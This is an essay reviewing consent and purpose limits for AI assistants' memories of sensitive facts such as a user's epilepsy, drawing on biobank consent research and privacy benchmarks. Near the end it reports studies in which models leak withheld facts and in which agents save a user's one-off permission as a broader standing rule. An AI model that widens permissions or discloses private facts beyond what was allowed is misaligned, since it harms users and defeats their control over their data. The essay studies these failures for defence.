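| Compare insurance | Too broad: the diagnosis could reach every insurer | Too narrow if the policy must cover epilepsy | Same as by task |

The topic wording fails because health is relevant to almost everything. Ana would have to trust the assistant's judgment each time, which is what she wanted to avoid by naming a purpose.

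The task wording is easy to understand, and it rules out three of the four requests. Ruling out the job application does little harm, since Ana can mention her epilepsy again if she wants an adjustment at the interview. But an assistant that ignores her diagnosis when she asks about insurance might recommend the cheapest policy and leave her with a large bill when the insurer refuses to pay for a seizure.

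The full flow looks no better in the table, but Ana can extend it in ways the shorter wordings don't allow. She could add "You may use it in travel advice that only I see" and "You may tell an insurer after I have approved the message." These rules separate advising Ana from informing other people, probably the distinction she cares about most. The drawback is the number of rules, since ten possible recipients, five kinds of health information and four conditions already make 200 combinations.

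Nissenbaum accepts fixing some parameters when the setting makes them obvious. Here the subject is Ana and the sender is her assistant, so neither needs stating. A reasonable compromise might be to combine the task wording with a default that the assistant tells outsiders only what the task requires. That would cover the search for a neurologist, which the full flow forbids if the assistant follows it literally, but it wouldn't help with the holiday.

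### Sharing a need instead of a diagnosis

The holiday problem has another solution, which some disabled people already use. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Participants either used an assistant at least twice a week or had done so before and cut back. They were aged 25 to 74, and eight reported more than one type of disability. The first author, who uses a wheelchair, conducted all the interviews over Zoom. The interviews lasted 44 to 86 minutes, and two researchers coded every transcript. The group was small, mostly white and unusually experienced with technology, so the study shows how some people reason but doesn't measure how common each view is.

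Six of the 12 participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis when asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability. One wanted suggestions for accessible outings and had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair, but had never named the underlying condition. Participants named a diagnosis mainly when the task was medical or when they expected the label to save them a long explanation. The label didn't always work. An assistant that had been told about one participant's muscular dystrophy still suggested getting up for a walk.

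Of the five parameters, these participants changed the information type. Ana could do the same. "I need regular sleep when I travel" would improve her holiday plans without revealing why she needs it, and she could let the assistant use it far more freely than "I have epilepsy." It still suggests a medical reason, but a hotel or airline would learn much less from it.

The interviews also show that "my assistant" is an ambiguous recipient. Six participants thought mainly of the assistant in the conversation. They felt it wouldn't judge them and found it easier to confide in than people. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and shared less than they would with someone they trusted. Two of those three were among the lightest users, so the difference may partly reflect experience. If a permission names only "the assistant", it is unclear whether Ana has agreed to anything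 the company does.

Seven participants were glad that memory meant they didn't have to repeat themselves. But assistants also used stored facts where they weren't relevant. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The same person kept a nutrition persona in another assistant, and got its unwanted diet advice when asking where to have dinner with a friend.

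### When the purpose is "to help"

Often nobody states a purpose when an assistant saves something. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in their saved memories. If an unrequested entry has a purpose, it is presumably to help the user, which rules out almost no uses of the entry.

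Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, attribute the difficulty to the loss of a fixed context. Developers used to choose privacy rules to suit a system's single application, but the same assistant now corrects grammar and discusses test results. They favor separate deployments, citing ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as services that keep medical data apart. This suits the neurologist but works less well for a holiday with epilepsy, which involves both health and travel. A critic could also object that people may not use any of these tools if they need a different one for every context. Ganesh and colleagues reply that a weak general safeguard can be worse than none if it encourages people to share more.

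Another option is to limit what each part of an agent can read. The lawyer Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, asks whether a purchasing agent needs entire litigation files or only a supplier's risk score. Ana's assistant could likewise give its flight-booking component the instruction "no overnight flights" without the diagnosis. This works when the operator knows in advance what the component will do.

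Some good uses of a memory are impossible to foresee. Suppose the assistant reads that a manufacturer has recalled Ana's epilepsy medication. Her permission covers only booking appointments, so on a strict reading the assistant should say nothing, although she would almost certainly want the warning. For this reason, one participant in the disability study rejected a control for each message. Asked to imagine specifying when a fact should apply, this person answered, "I can't define that." Four of the eight participants who discussed such a control didn't want it.

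But some unforeseen uses are riskier than others. Ana can tell the assistant to stop giving her unwanted warnings, but she can't take back a diagnosis it has sent to an employer. So it seems sensible to be lenient about advice that only Ana sees and strict about disclosure to anyone else. In Europe she would probably still need to agree to such advice, perhaps as a separate stated purpose, such as "warn me about risks to my health".

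### Facts about other people

If Ana asks the assistant to help her write to the parents of a pupil who had a seizure in class, the assistant learns something about a child who has never used it. Article 6 of the GDPR refers to people consenting to the processing of their own data, so Ana can't consent for the pupil. Under contextual integrity, the sender and the subject are different parties, and a norm may require consent from a parent or guardian. The obvious purpose here is to write the letter, and the assistant has little reason to remember the seizure once the letter is sent.

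A rule against remembering anything about other people would be too strict. If Ana mentions that a friend is allergic to nuts, the assistant should remember it when she plans dinner. Few friends would expect to be asked for consent, and this use is proper without it because it helps the friend and is limited to the dinner. Adding the allergy to an advertising profile would not be proper.

Assistants can also attribute a fact to the wrong person. A participant in the disability study who did research for clients found that the assistant had added a client's details to the participant's own profile, including jobs at organizations where the participant had never worked. Another participant used a sibling's account. A memory entry therefore needs to include its subject as well as its purpose, or the assistant might list the pupil's seizure as one of Ana's. Withdrawing consent is even harder,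 because the pupil's parents don't know the entry exists and Ana has no particular reason to delete it.

### Where an agent gets its norms

Many researchers now use contextual integrity to test or train language models. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) compared nine such works with the theory and found that they had mostly kept its vocabulary. Seven specified all five of its parameters. But all nine replaced norms with a stand-in, such as a law, a survey or a list of private data types, and none examined whether the norms it assumed were legitimate. Laws are an imperfect stand-in because a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, may still violate that person's privacy. Surveys record people's preferences, which a norm may rightly override, as the duty to report disease does.

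*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) accepts that norms are subjective and change over time, but makes the pragmatic argument that even partial adherence can make agents more trustworthy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu leave some room for this, provided that researchers don't claim to have preserved privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. Taheri and colleagues respond differently, by asking one community how it reasons about its own information. That is closer to the theory, although twelve people's views are still a starting point for finding norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, states the transmission principle explicitly because a model may be inconsistent in judging who ought to receive a document.

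The criticism matters less where Ana has written her own rule. An agent that follows "tell only the clinic I have chosen" doesn't need a theory of medical norms, though it may still fail to obey. The criticism matters much more for the defaults that apply when she hasn't given a rule, and for facts about her pupils and friends. An operator could survey its users and find that most are happy for the assistant to remember other people's illnesses, but the survey would have left out the people who are ill.

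## Asking for consent and letting people change it

Somebody has to ask Ana for permission when she is paying attention, and she needs a way to change it later, however well it is worded. The best evidence on adjustable consent comes from medicine. Biobanks have more experience with it than makers of assistants, who have only a few years' worth, and several biobanks have published figures on how often people use the controls they offer.

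### Broad and dynamic consent

A biobank may collect blood ten years before anyone designs the study that uses it, so the consent form can't describe that study. Most biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which is one permission covering many unspecified future uses. The form sets some limits on those uses, and an ethics committee usually has to approve each study.

In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) proposed moving biobank consent from paper to a personal online account. Participants could agree to everything, allow some types of research and refuse others, or ask to be contacted about each study. They could change these choices at any time, or pause messages during an illness. Software would bind the choices to the data cryptographically, so a laboratory receiving the data would also receive the conditions. Someone who objected to one kind of research could refuse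 it and stay in the biobank, whereas previously the only alternative to accepting it was often to leave.

An assistant built this way would show Ana a page listing the purposes she can consent to, instead of a single memory switch. The conditions she set on the use of the entry "Has epilepsy" would stay attached to it wherever the operator copied it.

The usual objection is consent fatigue, a weariness with repeated questions that Frazier and Joseph also expect in users of agents. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* adds that consent given out of routine loses the quality that made it valid. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* (Wallace and Miola, 2021) summarizes a more principled case for broad consent, made in 2013 by Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg. They argued that someone who gives broad consent has already decided to let others choose the studies. Asking that person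 about every study might make the decisions look trivial and make some people doubt that they are competent to take part.

Kaye and colleagues replied that dynamic consent doesn't compete with broad consent. People can use the online account to give broad consent, ask the biobank not to disturb them, and become more involved later if they wish. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, object that this reduces dynamic consent to software. Under broad consent, a biobank can already send people updates, and they can withdraw after reading one. In Bruns and Winkler's view, dynamic consent differs from broad consent only if it requires people to decide study by study, even those who would rather not.

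Bruns and Winkler also deny that every choice deserves respect. They imagine a man called Melvin who lets one study use his genetic data and refuses another, perhaps on a whim, by pressing the wrong button, or because a woman leads the second study. They see no moral duty to limit the use of his data on such grounds. Their argument has some force in research, where refusals may slow work that would help other people, but much less for Ana. Nobody else loses a treatment if her assistant stops using her diagnosis, so she hardly needs a good reason. She could also press the wrong button, but an assistant can make changes easy to reverse.

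*Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) is the most careful defense of broad consent. It argues that consent should inform people about the risks that matter, let them judge whether the research fits their values, and protect them for as long as the biobank holds their data. The main risk is a leak, which depends much more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on which study is running. So one long, private conversation with a professional at enrollment may protect people better than dozens of online requests that they answer with a relative looking on.

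They also don't think that letting people choose categories solves the problem. Someone might allow cancer research on the assumption that it never involves cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes a standard technique in cancer research, the biobank will keep using the samples, because it recorded the category and not the reason for choosing it. Ana could have the same problem if she chose a category such as "travel" with packing lists in mind and the assistant later began to fill in airline medical forms.

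Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that ordinary broad consent fails their second and third tests. They propose making it "deep" by having reviewers check every new study against the scope people originally agreed to, and by requiring the biobank to send regular updates, perhaps once a year. Without the updates, the consent would lapse. People may tire of updates too, but they can ignore an update, whereas they have to answer a request for consent. Some participants would still end up in research they dislike, a drawback that Mikkelsen and colleagues accept.

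### What people did when they could change their minds

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study was the first population biobank to use dynamic consent from the start. It enrolled 13,393 adults in a rural valley in northern Italy between 2011 and 2018. All participants answered every consent question on a screen at the study center, where staff could help. They had to say yes to some questions to take part. They could choose their answers to others, such as those about sharing data or what should happen to samples after death, and could change those answers online or by telephone.

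*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 22 participants, about one in 600, had changed their consent by 2018. The most common change concerned whether researchers should contact them about health findings. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, though one came more than five years later.

Australian Genomics, a research network, tried a web application called CTRL in a genetic study of heart disease. Using it was optional, since the patients had already joined the study in the usual way. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35 of the 226 people who heard about it during recruitment registered (15.5%), as did 56 of the 474 people invited by email after recruitment ended (11.8%). Most users logged in once, and nobody returned to change a choice between March 2020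 and July 2022. Many had asked for a message whenever researchers shared their data, but none of the 50 people who were sent one logged back in.

The CTRL team concluded that it had not observed consent fatigue. More than 90% of those who registered answered all the questions, and nobody asked for less contact. But the people most likely to tire of such requests had presumably never registered, so these results are weak evidence about the 85% who did not register.

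Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian program that tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition, provides a much larger sample. In *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) analyzed the choices of 18,212 people. Ten optional questions let them specify who could use their samples and data, and for what. Only 23.5% answered any of these questions, and the rest gave broad consent on another page. Among those who did answer, 78.2% allowed universities to use their data but only 33.7% allowed companies, a difference that a single yes would not have shown.

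The share of people who preferred broad consent depended heavily on how they came across the questions, so three-quarters is not a reliable estimate for people in general.

| How people reached the questions | People | Answered at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Optional page on a dashboard, no help from staff | 17,950 | 22.6% |
| Same page, after someone in the couple had asked staff about data or samples | 44 | 43.2% |
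| Part of the enrollment sequence, no help from staff | 86 | 87.2% |
| Part of the enrollment sequence, with staff present | 132 | 100% |

The program did not assign people to these groups at random. Most of the 86 had run into a technical problem with the main site, and the 132 belonged to an early pilot. Both groups are much smaller than the first. Still, a difference in who runs into technical problems is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 percentage points. Of the people on the main site who made no choices, 91% never opened the page, which sat below the test results on the dashboard, so they can hardly have rejected its questions.

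Later changes were more common than in CHRIS but still unusual. Of 4,081 people who had made choices on the main site, 272 (6.7%) changed at least one. About 61% of their changes came within an hour of the first answer, probably in the same session. Forty-two people revised their answers in the week after receiving their test results, and 43 did so after an email warned them that the site would close and their choices would become final. News of a large data breach at a telecommunications company had no visible effect, and after a breach at a health insurer, one person made five answers more restrictive.

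Across all groups, people made 1,785 changes. In about 80% of them, someone who had answered "Unsure" settled on yes or no. Only 168 were withdrawals, where someone changed a yes to a no.

None of these studies can show whether dynamic consent leads to better decisions. *Preparing patients for genomic testing in the era of precision oncology* (Hersch, Butow and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized pilot, CoGenT, that tried to find out. It recruited 120 people with advanced cancer who had just agreed to genetic testing of their tumors. Some were randomly assigned to receive a dynamic consent platform that offered information in layers and answered common questions, while the others received nothing extra. Of the platform users who completed the survey, 92% found it clear and 94% would recommend it. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their consent, their knowledge,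 or their decisional conflict (how torn or uncertain a person feels about a choice).

A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The patients had also already consented, so they had to imagine using the platform for a future decision. Even so, operators should be cautious about judging a consent screen by whether people say they like it.

### Contentment or inattention

People may leave their choices alone because they are happy with them, or because they have forgotten they exist. Wallace and Miola found signs of both in the same people when they held four small focus groups in June 2019. The participants were members of EXCEED, a health study of more than 10,000 people in the English Midlands. Wallace and Miola had expected enthusiasm for a dynamic consent website and found little. Participants trusted the researchers, and one asked them not to "bother us with lots and lots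 of questions". Yet many struggled to remember what they had agreed to. The participants belonged to the study's public engagement group, so they were probably more trusting than most members, and perhaps better informed.

Mackenzie's Mission strongly suggests that inattention affected first choices, since moving the questions had such a large effect. The later changes are harder to interpret. The closing notice was about as strong a prompt as a study can send, but only 43 people acted on it, about 1% of those who had made choices. If many participants had been unhappy with their answers, more should have responded, although an unknown number may not have opened the email. It is therefore plausible that most people who didn't respond were content with their choices, or at least had no strong objection.

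The CTRL team asks how much money such platforms deserve if hardly anyone uses them to change anything. The question is fair for elaborate websites, but low use is a poor argument against letting people change their minds. The 22 people in CHRIS who changed their choices got what they wanted, at no loss to the other 13,371. In a 2014 CHRIS survey, participants also valued being able to change their choices, even though most of them never did so.

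Surveys that only ask which kind of consent people prefer are mostly inconclusive. Haas and colleagues cite a review in which 71% of participants preferred detailed choices, while Bruns and Winkler cite a German study in which most cancer patients preferred broad consent. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of earlier studies, found that the number of options offered influences what people decide.

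### What users understand about an assistant's memory

Biobank participants at least know that they gave a sample, but many users of assistants don't know that anything has gone into memory. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), a study of privacy leaks from assistants' memories, 30 of 40 users did not notice when the system added a memory without an explicit notification, and 28 were entirely unaware when it used one. All of them felt that they lacked control.

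In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only as long as the conversation. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training. A third group, often with some technical background, described software that picks out or summarizes important points, which is closest to how saved memories work. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

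These beliefs affect whether a person would try to withdraw consent. If Ana thought memory ended with each conversation, she would have no reason to look for a page where she could withdraw it. If she thought her chat had already changed the model, she might assume withdrawing was pointless. One participant in the study suspected that a memory deleted on the screen might remain in the company's database.

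Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what controls they wanted. Participants wanted to approve memories before the system kept them, choose which ones it used for a given task, and set a date for deletion. They also wanted to see and remove what the assistant had inferred about them. But people who want such controls may not use them. One participant had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

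People also differ in where they want control. In interviews with users of AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted a store of memories they could edit, and never mentioned confirming each use.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 96% of ChatGPT memories were saved without a request, the figure that Taheri and colleagues cited. Participants used their right of access under the GDPR to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. The researchers searched the message before each saved memory for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", and treated the memory as unrequested if they found none. This search could miss requests in unusual words or in languages the search terms don't cover, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that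 users request few of the memories ChatGPT saves.

About 7% of the entries fell into the GDPR's special categories, most often health, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. This share is approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The data cover only saved facts, not the summaries that ChatGPT now builds in the background.

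### When to ask

An assistant could ask Ana for consent each time it saves something, each time it wants to use a memory for a new purpose, or at regular intervals.

The donated data show roughly how many questions the first option would involve. The researchers found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each, though all of these people were fairly heavy users with at least 100 conversations. Thirty-two questions over several months would be annoying but not impossible. If the assistant asked only about special categories, the average would fall to about two. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, recommends roughly this, with consent for riskier categories and short notices when a memory is saved that give the purpose, retention period and risks.

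Asking at the moment of saving works well for Ana's first permission, because she has just mentioned her epilepsy and knows why, but it works badly for later purposes that neither she nor the assistant can foresee. It also requires Ana to be present. A background process that rewrites a summary from many chats may combine three harmless remarks into a sensitive line while she is asleep, and the assistant would have to hold that line back until she returned. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, a "pending" state for each new memory until the user approves, edits or rejects it.

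A standing rule could spare Ana most of these questions. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American users about things they had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget. They drew 15 categories from 179 such incidents. Some, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the categories the law treats as sensitive. They built FENCE, a filter that lets users choose categories and keeps any conversation touching them out of memory, unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories afterward, and described FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy.

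The test was small, and Xu and colleagues chose people who already had something they wanted forgotten. If someone like Ana protected health information, FENCE would keep her epilepsy out of memory, along with anything else she mentioned in the same chat. She could not tell it to remember the diagnosis only for medical appointments. FENCE would suit her better after she withdraws consent, when she doesn't want the assistant to pick up the diagnosis again from a passing remark.

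Asking Ana at each new purpose is most useful because she can see what is at stake. "May I tell this insurer that you have epilepsy?" is much easier to answer than a general question about insurance months earlier. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new purpose. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* raises the same problem for research: how different a use must be before the biobank asks again, and who decides. If the assistant asked before every reminder and packing list, Ana would soon tap yes without reading. It could instead ask only before telling someone new, and mention its other uses in passing. It would also need to word its questions carefully, since a question about epilepsy on a shared screen can disclose her condition before she has agreed to share it.

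*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a model on people's preferences about how assistants use their memories, but warns that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose anything. An operator who predicts what Ana would say still needs to ask her before doing any of these. Preferences learned from many people may also be wrong for one of them. A prediction could reasonably help an assistant decide when to keep quiet about Ana's epilepsy, or when to ask, but it shouldn't lead the assistant to email an employer.

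Periodic review catches problems the other two miss, such as an entry that is wrong or one whose purpose has ended because Ana has changed clinics. The EXCEED participants thought that two or three contacts a year would be about right, and 32 entries would not take long to read. But if the assistant starts misusing a memory in February and the next review is in June, the misuse could continue for four months. Mackenzie's Mission suggests tying reviews to events as well as dates, since people reconsidered when they received their test results. Good times for Ana to review might be when she finishes the task she shared a fact for, or when she connects a new app.

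Whatever the timing, the question should appear where Ana is already looking. Many people may miss it if the operator relies on a settings menu, since only 22.6% found an optional page in Mackenzie's Mission. If the question is unavoidable, people may answer just to get past it. The only reassuring evidence is that people who enrolled with staff beside them said yes about as often as everyone else (69% against 66%) and chose "Unsure" less often. If Ana closes the question without answering, the assistant should treat that as a no, because European law requires explicit consent for health data.

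### Where the comparison with biobanks breaks down

The strongest argument for broad consent depends on a feature of biobanks that assistants lack. Mikkelsen and colleagues can recommend a single careful consent because the main risk is much the same whichever study uses the sample. The risk that an assistant's stored data will leak is also much the same whatever the data is used for, but the risk from use varies enormously between private advice and disclosure to outsiders. A single broad permission would cover both uses.

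Broad consent in research also relies on an independent committee that can refuse a study. Nobody outside the company reviews each new use of Ana's memory, and the company may earn money from the uses it approves. The EXCEED participants trusted a university, and people won't necessarily trust an operator in the same way.

In other respects Ana is better placed than a biobank participant. Research on a stored sample takes place years later and out of sight, so a participant has little reason to think about it again. Ana is often there when her assistant uses a memory, and she may notice when it brings up her epilepsy at the wrong moment. She can object then, and the operator can easily ask her. The fact that biobank participants rarely change their consent is therefore a poor guide to how often she would use such a control.

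A large biobank may use its samples in hundreds of projects a year, with people checking each one. A busy assistant could consult its memory that often in a few weeks, which is too often for Ana or a committee to review every use. Unless the operator builds a separate check, the model carrying out a task also has to judge whether Ana's permission covers it, often with her diagnosis already in its context.

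## Keeping each use of a memory within its purpose

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to apply for a job at another primary school, which involves filling in an online form and writing a covering letter. She still lets it use information about her epilepsy only for booking medical appointments. The operator can enforce that rule in the instructions given to the model, in the software that picks which memories reach the model, or at the points where information enters storage or leaves the system.

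### One job application under three controls

If the operator relies on an instruction, the software puts all of Ana's memories into the context, including "Has epilepsy", along with a sentence such as "Use health information only for medical appointments." The model reads the form, decides what kind of task this is and writes the answers. One box is labeled "Is there anything else you would like us to know?" The model has to recognize that a full answer would break Ana's rule, and nothing outside the model checks its answer.

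Before the model reads anything, a filter classifies the request as a job application and passes on only the memories whose attached purpose matches. The model receives Ana's teaching experience but not her diagnosis, so it can't disclose the diagnosis however the form words its questions. The filter has to cover every route into the context. If it doesn't cover Ana's calendar, the assistant will read "Neurology, epilepsy review" when it looks for a free day for an interview.

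The operator can also limit what the assistant may store or send. When the assistant booked the neurologist, it could have kept the date and the clinic's name and discarded the reason for the visit. That would keep Ana's epilepsy out of the job application, but she would have to mention it again for the next booking. A separate program could instead check the finished form and block it if it contains health information, but it would have to recognize the diagnosis however the model worded it.

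### What models reveal when they have to judge

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave when they can see every memory. The researchers invented adults aged 21 to 70 and gave each three life events, such as a promotion or an affair. A language model then wrote seven facts about each event for each of nine areas of life, including health, finance and housing. The ten profiles they used averaged 147 facts.

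They also wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a goal and a recipient, such as applying to a bank loan officer for a loan. To decide which facts belonged in which message, they had GPT-5 judge each pairing of fact and task ten times in each of three roles: someone who guards privacy closely, a pragmatist, and someone unconcerned about privacy. They kept a label only if the judgments were unanimous. On average, a task needed about seven of the facts and required the model to withhold 84. The remaining facts were ambiguous and didn't count.

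Each model received all the memories and an instruction to write a complete message to the recipient, and did every task five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, listed the facts each message stated outright.

The benchmark counts violations by fact, not by message. If Ana were one of the profiles, revealing her diagnosis in even one of the five messages for any task that called for withholding it would count as a violation. The violation rate is the share of facts to be withheld that the model revealed at least once. A second measure, completeness, is the average share of the needed facts that a message included. It is necessary because a model that wrote nothing would have a violation rate of zero.

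| Model | Violation rate, five attempts per task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between leaking less and including more of the needed facts, and GPT-4o did the least of both. But GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B included nearly the same share of the needed facts, while Qwen leaked almost three times as many of the unneeded ones, so a model that leaks more is not always more useful. GPT-5's score may be slightly inflated because GPT-5 also supplied the labels.

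Models were better at choosing a topic than at choosing details within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed but also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. Other leaks were unrelated to the message's topic. Messages from GPT-5 and Qwen disclosed a suspended nursing license to a landlord, a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office, and a withheld bonus to an emergency room.

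The leaks accumulated with use. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6%, or 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. This is partly because small chances of a leak add up over many messages. A rate that seems negligible for one job application could matter to someone who uses an assistant every day. GPT-5 also leaked different facts on different attempts at the same task, so even if Ana checked one letter and found no leak, the next could still contain one.

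The researchers gave GPT-5 three further prompts. One stressed finishing the task, another asked for only necessary information, and the strictest demanded the "absolute minimum" and put privacy above everything else. The stricter prompts reduced violations, but the messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a Qwen model reason before it answered worked better, reducing violations with almost no loss of completeness.

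All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the assistants people use now. The tasks were also single messages without tools. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoids CIMemories in its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only together and many of the released labels are empty. On the other hand, DeepSeek-R1 counted only facts that a message stated in full, so the benchmark did not count hints.

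Training can improve or worsen a model's judgment about what to share. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to respect context reduced its violations on CIMemories from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may start to volunteer private matters, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

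There is less evidence about the products people used in 2026. The *FORGETMENOT* audit, from June and July of that year, found that Gemini leaked 31.9% of the tested memories to an outside email recipient. This was a proof of concept that apparently used specially crafted content, so it shows that Gemini can leak memories by email but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

An agent may also loosen a permission when writing it down. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined notes that agents saved after a user gave permission for something. Between 69% and 94% of the notes by Claude models stated a standing rule, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6. The study was about unsafe actions, not privacy, but the same habit could turn "you can tell this school I need an adjustment" into a general permission to tell employers. The operator should therefore store Ana's own words, or a setting she chose, instead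 of the model's summary.

### Keeping to a permitted level of detail

Ana might let the school know that she has a health condition but not which one. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tests limits of this kind by arranging personal facts in trees that run from general to specific. San Francisco, for example, sits below California, which sits below the United States. Each of the 16,105 samples combines an invented profile, a task and a limit such as "country only". If the model writes "from California", it breaks that limit even though it never names the city.

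The benchmark covers location, age, race and ethnicity, and occupation, but not health. Eleven models broke the limit in an average of 10.0% of cases as judged by one model and 13.7% as judged by another. For Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, the figures were 10.7% and 15.2%. The rates differed fairly little between models and far more between tasks. Under a complete ban on revealing someone's occupation, models revealed it in 0.2% of cases when they recommended productivity habits and in 68.7% when they described the person's professional background. When the task and the limit conflicted in this way, models pointed out the conflict in only 1.6% of outputs.

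Models broke vague limits more often than precise ones. When the secret was a specific job, they revealed more than allowed in 15.7% of cases if they could name a group of similar roles, 24.6% if they could name only the field, and 35.6% if they could name only the sector. Under a complete ban the rate was 30.8%, slightly lower than under the vaguest limit. Ana might therefore be taking a risk if she gives the instruction "Mention a health condition, but not which one."

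In 62% of the violations, the model revealed something more specific than the limit allowed, but not the exact fact. Often it described the secret instead of naming it. Told to hide that someone was a special-education teacher, one model wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs." A search for the exact value missed more than 80% of the violations. The program that inspects Ana's finished form could miss violations in the same way, because a search for "epilepsy" would not catch "I am unable to drive following a seizure."

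The two judging models agreed with human annotators on the level of detail in 82% to 87% of outputs. People also find it difficult to decide what counts as disclosure. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people annotated messages written by agents, and two people judging the same message agreed on whether it leaked something sensitive only 78% of the time. Suppose the school's form asks whether Ana needs any adjustments for the interview. Some people would want their assistant to mention flickering lights, and others would be horrified if it did. Better training can't tell the model which Ana would want, so the model has to ask her.

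### Filtering memories before the model reads them

*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) compares removing memories from the context with changing how the prompt presents them. For each request, a model reads the question and all the retrieved memories and notes what each memory is, whom it concerns and whether it is still current. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to these notes and drops whatever doesn't qualify. One version judges whole entries, while the other splits them, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a separate claim about battery life.

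On a benchmark of 1,200 questions about the misuse of memories, the filters reduced failures by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points compared with inserting every retrieved memory unchanged. On another benchmark, the version that splits entries reduced leaks from one area of life into another by 29.5 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 15 points for Kimi-K2.6, but made no significant difference for GPT-OSS-120B. Changing how the memories that passed the filter were labeled made no reliable difference. This is some evidence that filtering memories helps more than wording them carefully, though the test covered only two layouts.

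The filters also discarded useful memories. Cases in which the assistant wrongly failed to apply a preference rose by 7.6 points with whole entries and 5.3 points with split ones.

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's consent in its benchmark. The benchmark has 1,000 invented users in finance, medicine, education and mental support, and the experiments used 100 of them, with 5,400 requests. Some requests need only harmless preferences. Others need private facts, and the user either allows or refuses their use.

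Their own design, SP-Mem, keeps two stores. When it saves a conversation, it replaces private values with vaguer ones in the memory that the assistant can search, and puts the exact values in a protected store. Ana's searchable entry might read "has a long-term condition", while the protected store holds "epilepsy". When a request arrives, SP-Mem checks whether the task needs a private value and, if so, asks the user for permission. It fetches only the values the task needs if the user agrees, and the model uses the vaguer entries if the user refuses.

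After a refusal, about 1.2% of SP-Mem's replies still contained exact private values. The true rate of exposure was probably higher, because the test counted only exact values and PDC-Bench suggests that descriptions and near misses are the larger part of the problem. SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but depending on the model, it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that needed private information. It also lets users answer only yes or no to each request. It would stop at the school's form and ask Ana, but it couldn't store "medical appointments only" and apply that rule by itself.

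### Binding a memory to its audience

The sharpest way to filter is to ignore what a memory means and look only at who is present. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, attaches to each memory the set of people who took part in the conversation where the assistant learned it. A memory m may enter a later conversation C only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

where V(C) is everyone in the present conversation and Aud(m) is the memory's audience. In words, everyone here now must already have been there then. If the software can't tell who is present, it admits only public information.

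The check happens before the model reads anything, because redacting a secret from the reply doesn't undo the model's exposure to it. Inspecting the reply can also miss that exposure, since a model can give an acceptable answer with a forbidden fact in its context.

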